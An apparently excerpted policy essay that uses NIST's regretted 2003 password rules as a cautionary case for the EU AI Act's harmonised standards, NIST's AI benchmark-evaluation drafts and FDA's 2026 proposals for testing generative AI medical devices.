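In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote an appendix on passwords for *Special Publication 800-63*, a 2004 guide to secure logins for federal agencies. He told the Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he had wanted to study real passwords first, but NIST's computer administrators refused to show him any, so he relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s. NIST admitted in the appendix that it had little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules.

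What it had instead was a formula that measured a password's strength in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counted for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 each, and the ninth to the twentieth for 1.5 each. These values came from research around 1950 on how well people can predict the next letter of an English text. A system that insisted on a capital letter and a character that wasn't a letter earned 6 more bits. An eight-character password was therefore worth

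4 + 7 × 2 = 18 bits, or 24 bits with the rule.

In theory, the rule made guessing 64 times harder, but most people obeyed it in the same few ways, with a capital at the front and a digit or exclamation mark at the end. An attacker who knew this could try "Password1" early and lose very little time.

NIST wrote its guidelines for federal agencies, but companies, universities and websites adopted similar rules, often requiring a new password every 90 days. NIST wasn't solely to blame for that habit, since a 1985 Defense Department guideline had already recommended changing passwords at least once a year.

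The missing data became available in 2009, when a hacker stole about 32 million unencrypted passwords from the company RockYou and they leaked online. Matt Weir and his colleagues ran cracking programs against these and other stolen lists, and reported in 2010 that NIST's formula was a poor guide to how well passwords held up. The same year, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied old accounts at a university that had made people change their passwords every three months. Given a person's earlier password, they could work out a later one in fewer than five guesses for 17% of accounts. If they could test guesses on their own computer, they succeeded for 41%, usually within seconds.

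In 2011, a Carnegie Mellon study of 5,000 people found that passwords of at least 16 characters, with no other rule, were harder to predict and less annoying to users than eight-character passwords with required symbols. NIST's formula had scored both policies at 30 bits.

NIST reversed its advice in 2017, and Burr told the Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." The new guidelines told agencies that they should not require passwords to mix different types of characters, or require users to change them regularly without signs of a breach. They also said agencies must check new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones. In the 2025 revision, "should not" became "shall not", and the minimum length rose to 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

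This is a fairly pure case of premature codification, followed by about seven years of lock-in after the 2010 research. NIST could rewrite its own guide, but everyone who had copied it had to be persuaded separately. Microsoft didn't drop forced password changes from its recommended Windows settings until 2019, and the payment-card industry's security standard still lists a change every 90 days as one way to comply in some cases.

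### How a committee writes a standard

Burr's appendix was one agency's guidance, but most technical standards come from committees. The main committees for AI belong to the international bodies ISO and IEC and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. The members of these bodies are mostly national standards organisations, which send experts to draft the standards. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, so large companies can take part more easily than charities.

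The first European standard written for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, shows the usual order of events.

1. Someone proposes a standard. For EN 18286 and its companions, this was the European Commission, which sent CEN and CENELEC a formal request in May 2023.
2. A working group drafts the text and tries to settle objections by discussion. This took until the autumn of 2025.
3. National members comment and vote on the draft, a stage called the enquiry. They received the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025.
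4. The working group revises the text and the members vote on it again. This second vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue of iTeh, which sells standards.
5. The standards bodies publish the result. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026.
6. National bodies adopt the standard as their own and withdraw any that conflict with it. The committee normally reviews it within five years.

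Some organisations are less formal. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) contrast ISO's voting procedures and rules on balanced representation with the "rough consensus" that internet engineers look for. They add that consortia of companies, which spread from about the 1980s, work faster because they consult fewer people.

A European standard gains legal force only if the European Commission finds that it matches the law's requirements and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If a standard turns out to be inadequate, a member state can object and the Commission can withdraw the reference. EN 18286 got its reference through a Commission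 decision and took legal effect on 14 October 2026.

A private committee thus writes text with much of the effect of law. The European Ombudsman took up a complaint about the openness of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. The consumer group ANEC did work on EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But one consumer group among many company experts can improve a clause more easily than it can change what the standard is about.

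### What Europe asked for

The AI Act's standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, policing or running a power grid. They are separate from the Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission requested standards for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requested standards on quality management and on checking compliance.

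The job went to a joint committee called JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC explain that the committee adopts texts that ISO and IEC have finished or are working on where it can, which saves years of work and spares companies from following two sets of rules. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was an obvious candidate for quality management.

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for organisations that make or use AI. An auditor who certifies a company checks that it has an AI policy, has made particular people responsible, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The auditor doesn't test the company's models, and the standard contains no benchmark, maximum error rate or list of abilities that a model must not have. Two makers of hiring software could both be certified even if one program wrongly rejected twice as many good applicants as the other,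 provided each maker had followed its procedures for measuring and handling errors.

That alone would not have ruled it out, since EN 18286 isn't a test of models either. The difficulty was that ISO/IEC 42001 has an organisation set its own objectives for AI and manage the risks to them, while the AI Act is about harm that a product may do to people's health, safety or rights, whatever the company's objectives. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had made a similar point in 2024 about existing international standards on AI risk.

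So the committee wrote its own text, which Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls a "home-grown European Standard". He noted that it had overtaken another draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which JTC 21 was developing with the international bodies. The earlier work still influenced the text. According to iTeh's *prEN 18286*, annexes to the draft show how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. In *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body BSI tells companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 how to build on it. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has a head start, but that certificate doesn't bring the presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

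### A law that waited for its standards

The Commission originally wanted all the standards by the end of April 2025. By that October they were so late that the governing boards took exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and set the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

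Legislators then moved the law's deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
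| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates, which the National Law Review reports, give companies another 16 months in the first case and a year in the second. The amendments also create more work for the committees. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission is to request standards that would let a company meet the AI Act and the older product-safety laws together.

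There was a good argument for waiting. Without standards, thousands of companies would each have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and national authorities would have guessed differently. But the delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protections for longer because a committee was late. When a law depends on harmonised standards, the people who write them gain some control over when it takes effect, even if nobody intended that.

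By late 2026 the committee had finished the part that depended least on unsettled science. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for governance, documentation and control over a product's life, which supports Article 17 of the Act. A company needs to know who approves a release and where the test records are, and other industries have decades of experience with both. Deciding how to test whether a hiring program is accurate and robust enough is much harder, and was left to companion standards due by the end of the year.

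### NIST tries again

NIST's recent work on AI is more cautious than its password appendix. On 30 January 2026 it published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. In these evaluations, a program gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and acknowledges that such evaluations can't meet every objective. NIST also asked readers which practices were established and which were only emerging.

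AI 800-2 takes an evaluator through three stages.

| Stage | What the draft recommends | What it leaves to the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a test | Define the objective first, then pick a benchmark that fits it | Which abilities or dangers to test for, and which benchmark |
| Running it | Write down the settings, track the runs and look for bugs | Prompts, tools and the number of attempts |
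| Reporting it | Give the statistical uncertainty, share details and qualify any claims | What score is good enough |

The password appendix turned a guess into a number that administrators could apply without thinking. AI 800-2 sets no such number, so people have less to copy blindly, but buyers also can't use it to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, calls the draft a solid foundation but argues that it pays too little attention to reliability, meaning whether a system performs consistently and how badly it fails. It cites tests of 14 leading models across more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

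An accuracy score doesn't show how consistently an AI agent succeeds. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance on every task. If both try each task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks, but the second does so on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. A company could keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it can't do, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail. The draft mentions repeated trials, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton group, which used five runs per task, wanted NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement.

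Others began building on AI 800-2 while it was still a draft. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, completed *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. The network based the guide most notably on AI 800-2 and linked to the January version. That choice is less surprising because the NIST centre behind AI 800-2 had also founded the network, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Within six months, one agency's draft had become a reference for public bodies on five continents. The guide is voluntary and easy to amend, so this is an early lead in Arthur's sense rather than lock-in.

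The guide's scope is a better reason for concern. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, assessments that need expert judges, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. It also leaves out most of what is specific to testing agents. The omissions include many of the tests that matter most for severe harm. The network has good practical reasons for starting with automated tests, which are cheap and will probably be the first that a new evaluator runs. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure qualities that a machine can easily score. People who write standards face the same pressure, because they will most readily agree on tests that are easy to describe.

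NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft on measuring how much SI adds to what people can do.

### Who sets the norm in the meantime

While the committees work, companies keep testing their models and publishing the results. Abdu and Jacobs argue that policymakers have started to treat these evaluations as if they were standards. In other industries, they write, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it. In AI, the evaluations came first and have taken the standard's place. They benefit from the reputation standards have for neutrality and expert agreement, although their makers never had to consult anyone with an opposing interest. Since nobody has agreed which evaluation to use for which purpose, a company can also choose the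 ones that suit it.

Abdu and Jacobs give the example of Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He said the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with that for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for money for measurement research. They see this as a way of putting off regulation while keeping the industry's experts at the centre. It may have had that effect, but Amodei was right about the science, and NIST's password rules are an example of what happens when an agency writes rules without it.

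Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, with a real say for the public and for experts in the harms concerned. This seems right for decisions about which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable, because more benchmark data won't settle them and waiting for it leaves them to the companies. This order is more doubtful for test methods. NIST fixed its method for judging passwords seven years before it got its evidence. Abdu and Jacobs also don't think formal standards would solve everything. They note that powerful companies have used complex standards to keep out competitors, and have influenced committees through funding and membership.

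In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed setting standards early and revising them as needed. The EU would set up a vetted group of independent researchers, possibly within the AI Act's scientific panel, to maintain standards for evaluating general-purpose models. The group would keep four aims constant and update the methods. Paskov and colleagues argued that rigid standards could do harm because models' abilities can improve suddenly and benchmark questions leak into training data.

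- Internal validity means that a result is true of the test itself, and not an accident of wording or too few runs.
- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that someone else who repeats the test gets the same answer.
- Portability means that another organisation can run the test on its own equipment without much trouble.

Their example of weak external validity is Meta's Llama 3, which anyone can download. Meta had tested whether the model would comply with requests for harmful material, but anyone who downloads it can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A good score was therefore weak evidence of what the released model might be used for. A standard that required external validity would have caught this problem without naming any benchmark.

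The first three aims are now requirements in the EU's Code of Practice, as the international network's guide mentions. Paskov and colleagues addressed their paper to the Code's drafters, among others, and may have influenced them, but the ideas are common in the social sciences and the drafters could have found them elsewhere. The Code lacks the more original half of the proposal, a group of researchers whose main job is to keep the methods up to date.

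### Process or particular tests

Many standards writers now prefer to standardise the testing process. In August 2026, NIST published another draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). For a planned international standard on AI testing, NIST has outlined a framework in which an organisation defines its objectives, derives requirements from them and then chooses its methods. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 take much the same approach.

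Like the duties in the EU Code, a rule about process should outlast any particular test, and it can cover products as different as a chatbot and a crane. It also suits AI because the pause between research and investment that Clark's rule requires may never come.

A company can follow a careful process and still choose a weak test. It can define a narrow objective, pick a benchmark that its product passes, record everything and satisfy an auditor. The results of two such companies may not be comparable, which defeats one of the main purposes of a standard. Orange Book evaluations produced a lot of documentation, but the evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. A standard for AI that covers only process could have the same result.

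A sensible compromise would be to standardise now what is easy to undo. Committees could require every evaluator to report the number of runs, the prompts and tools, and the spread of results, because a bad reporting rule wastes some time but doesn't certify anything as safe. Where a law requires a specific test or pass mark, the committee could put it in an annex that expires after a year or two unless the members vote to keep it. The people who want to keep a test would then have to make the case for it, whereas under the usual procedure anyone who wants to remove an outdated test has to persuade a committee that may not look at it for five years. The international standard for pulse oximeters went nine years between its last two editions. Companies would dislike the uncertainty of expiry dates, and a committee short of time might renew everything.

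## Generative AI medical devices: choosing the test in 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA asked the public how it should test medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that create new text, images or sound. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper rather than draft guidance, listed 26 questions and was open for comment until 19 October. NIST, by contrast, set its password rules before it had good evidence. Companies are already offering generative AI devices to patients, so a pattern for evaluating them may form before FDA chooses a test.

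### Why sensitivity and specificity aren't enough

IDx-DR answers one question about each patient, and a reading centre can work out the right answer. Testers then only have to count the missed cases and false alarms. A chatbot that advises someone with chest pain may ask several questions, explain possible causes, suggest a drug and say whether to go to hospital. Two good replies may be worded very differently, and a reply can be right about whether to go to hospital but wrong about the drug. The same question may also get a different reply the next day.

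Testers could still measure the chatbot's sensitivity for heart attacks, but that would cover only a small part of what it does. Covering everything this way would take very large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, testers need about 3,000 conversations without a single dangerous reply. Repeating this for each of 20 medical complaints in each of five languages would take 300,000 conversations, and qualified reviewers would have to judge them all.

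### Two kinds of risk

FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the scheme in detail.

The independence axis runs from plain information, such as a heart disease risk score, through advice that directs someone to act and actions that a clinician supervises, to fully autonomous action. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke treatment could do far more harm.

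FDA would judge how directive a reply is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it rank as less directive. It would also consider how a long conversation might drift from information into instructions. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a harm, so a device could not get a perfect safety score that way.

According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III.

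### An exam for software

Doctors pass exams, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but they are not tested on every patient they might meet. FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for generative AI devices, which would start with benchmarks on ten subjects.

| Group | What the benchmarks would cover |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the device's purpose, even when a user tries to manipulate it; admitting uncertainty |
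| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations such as doses; clear communication |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions; performance across different groups of patients |
| Acting as an agent | Planning and carrying out several steps, with human checks before irreversible ones |

The maker would have to test the finished product rather than the underlying model. This is sensible because Gringras found that the software around a model can change how safely the model behaves.

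Next would come "clinical confirmation", for which FDA describes five methods in order of increasing rigour:

1. running the device on records of real patients
2. shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a real clinic but its output does not affect care
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. having clinicians judge its performance on real cases
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

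Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". Another AI model could grade the answers if it was qualified and independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the model used in the device.

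The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam is good evidence about a doctor partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually also do simpler, untested things. Language models' abilities are more uneven, so a good score is weaker evidence about their untested abilities. A device could also match the median clinician's error rate and still do a different kind of harm, because thousands of patients might get the same wrong advice before anyone noticed.

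A common exam would make products easier to compare, but it would also give makers a reason to tailor their products to it, and a public benchmark's questions may already be in a model's training data. FDA recognises the problem of leaked questions and is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

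### One device under the scheme

Suppose a company makes a phone app for people with heart failure, who can retain dangerous amounts of water. Every morning, patients chat with the app about their weight, breathing and swelling.

| What the app does | Independence | If it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the salt content on food labels | Gives information | Usually limited harm |
| Tells patients when to take an extra water tablet, following their doctor's plan | Directs action | Serious harm |
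| Tells patients whether to go to hospital | Directs action | Possibly death |

The company first runs 1,000 scripted conversations, of which 200 describe emergencies. The app misses four of these, a miss rate of 2%, though the true rate could be as high as about 5%. It also wrongly recommends hospital in 5% of the other 800 conversations, producing 40 false alarms and 196 correct alarms in total.

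The company then tries shadow deployment. Nurses handle 5,000 real conversations while the app's advice stays hidden. If 1% of these are emergencies, the test includes only 50, and even if the app caught them all, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. With the same 5% rate of false alarms, the app would recommend about 250 unnecessary hospital visits for 50 necessary ones. This problem did not show up in the scripted test because so many of its cases were emergencies, just as so many of the cases in the reader studies of mammography software were cancers.

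Shadow deployment also gives the company little evidence of how a whole conversation with a chatbot would go, because patients who never see the app's questions can't answer them. Actors can answer, but they aren't frightened or short of breath. The company would need a prospective study to find out whether real patients understand and follow the advice, which seems justified for an app that tells people when to go to hospital.

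After the app goes on sale, the developer of its language model releases an update. The company repeats its 1,000 scripted conversations, and the app now misses eight emergencies instead of four. The miss rate may have doubled, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Having clinicians review 500 real conversations a month wouldn't quickly show which, because only about five would be emergencies. The company would need a much larger set of emergency cases, which would be easiest to require before the first sale.

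### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates.

Innolitics strongly favours the trade, arguing that a study before sale measures one version of a product at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper reviews, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound. Monitoring would also fill a gap that FDA left in its rules for retinal and mammography software.

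However, monitoring finds many failures only after they have hurt someone, and only if someone establishes what the right answer was. FDA may also be less willing to make the trade than the paper suggests. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to make up for some uncertainty. She adds that, in her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

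Many device makers will also depend on a model that another company can change. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, including how they will announce updates. Device makers could then cite that information in their applications, but a developer that earns little from medical products may not provide it.

### TEMPO: patients first, authorization later

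A pilot programme called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) already goes further than the discussion paper. Participants can offer a device to patients without first getting FDA authorization, and collect data while patients use it.

FDA named the glucose-sensor company Dexcom as the pilot's first participant on 22 July 2026. Dexcom's programme is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and gives patients tailored guidance and "AI insights". FDA continues to evaluate the programme during the pilot. FDA (2026) plans to admit up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or roughly 40 in all. Participants must intend their devices for care under ACCESS, a Medicare model that pays for measurable improvements in health rather than individual services. They must also collect, monitor and report real-world data on their devices' intended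 uses.

MedTech Dive names Limbic as another participant. Limbic's AI voice agent, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, is a clearer example of generative AI.

TEMPO reverses the usual order, in which a maker collects evidence, FDA decides and patients then use the product. One advantage is that FDA gets data on patients' health, which the first reviews of IDx-DR and ContaCT did not measure. But the data may be hard to interpret without a comparison group. People tend to seek therapy when they feel especially bad, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later anyway. If patients improve while using Limbic's product, FDA will need to know how similar patients did without it.

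The first participants could have a lasting influence even if FDA never requires their methods. They will help determine which outcomes people measure, for how long and in which patients, and later companies will want comparable results. If a participant's device later wins De Novo classification, it could become the predicate for competitors' devices. FDA would also find it harder to refuse authorization to a product that thousands of patients already rely on, although it would have better evidence for refusing.

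### Has FDA authorized a generative device?

In June 2026, the California company UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared the first medical software to use "patient-facing" large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But after the August paper, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any generative device.

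The disagreement seems to be about what counts as a generative AI medical device. In 2024 the FDA used the term for products in which a generative model is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. One could reasonably include the app because the conversation is part of how it functions, or exclude it because its essential output is the dose.

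FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. UpDoc used the 510(k) route and named d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients type their readings, as its predicate. Both belong to a class II category called "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". In the summary FDA published with the clearance, UpDoc lists chat and voice as new ways to enter data and concludes that the app raises no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

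On that view, the app didn't need a new kind of test. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software documentation, cybersecurity measures and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. UpDoc did no clinical testing. The decision summary doesn't mention a language model or report how often the app records the wrong number when a patient speaks. FDA may have seen tests of this in the confidential file.

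The app's design limits the damage from a misheard number. By default, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time, so the app could tell someone taking 40 units of insulin to take at most 8 more. If a patient reports a symptom the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. FDA also limited the app to prescription use and excluded people with type 1 diabetes. Because the app went through 510(k) review rather than De Novo classification, FDA wrote no new special controls for conversational software.

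The clearance included a change control plan that allows UpDoc to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin to the app's instructions and interface. In an ordinary app, this is mostly translation. If UpDoc also adds languages to the conversation, the model will have to understand numbers and symptoms in each new language, which the August paper would test separately. The plan requires new versions to pass every software test and keep the fixed dosing logic, but the public summary doesn't describe how UpDoc would test the model's understanding.

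Treating chat as data entry is defensible for this app, but a later company could use UpDoc as a predicate for an app that relies more heavily on the model. ScreenPoint's use of a wrist-fracture detector as the predicate for breast software shows how different a device and its predicate can be. Covington notes that FDA's policy on change control plans also "emerged by precedent". The first plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorized them and FDA issued guidance.

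Other products may provide a better test. FDA has granted breakthrough status, which IDx-DR also had, to tools that draft chest X-ray reports and to one that analyses pathology images. Breakthrough status isn't authorization, but a company whose program writes the report would struggle to describe that text as data entry.

### What people told FDA

Patients, clinicians and companies sent FDA hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing healthcare providers argued that developers should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because developers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is reasonable for the model itself, but only a hospital can see how its own staff and patients use it.

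In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, companies may rank similar products differently and design around the boundaries between categories instead of reducing risk. The Chamber doesn't want the grid to become an unofficial new set of device classes, or FDA to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it. It also objects to the word "competency", which could suggest that software has general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. FDA's ten subjects already include many specific tasks, so this objection is partly about wording.

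Some patient advocates and researchers think the proposal covers too little. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but said vendors don't always keep their products working well. She considers general-purpose chatbots, which FDA doesn't currently oversee, one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. A demanding test for medical devices could also push companies towards products that don't have to pass it. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", many companies were already focusing on uses that don't trigger device rules.

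Lawyers disagree about how much of the plan FDA could carry out under existing law, and the agency deliberately left the question open. Lenz thinks the tests before sale fit existing processes but the monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, a sensitive point because US states license doctors. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, argued after a 2024 meeting that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

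If monitoring does need new legislation, FDA can't safely accept weaker evidence before sale until Congress acts, because it might be unable to enforce the monitoring it would require in exchange. Until then, makers of conversational devices can still use the 510(k) route, with UpDoc's app as a predicate.
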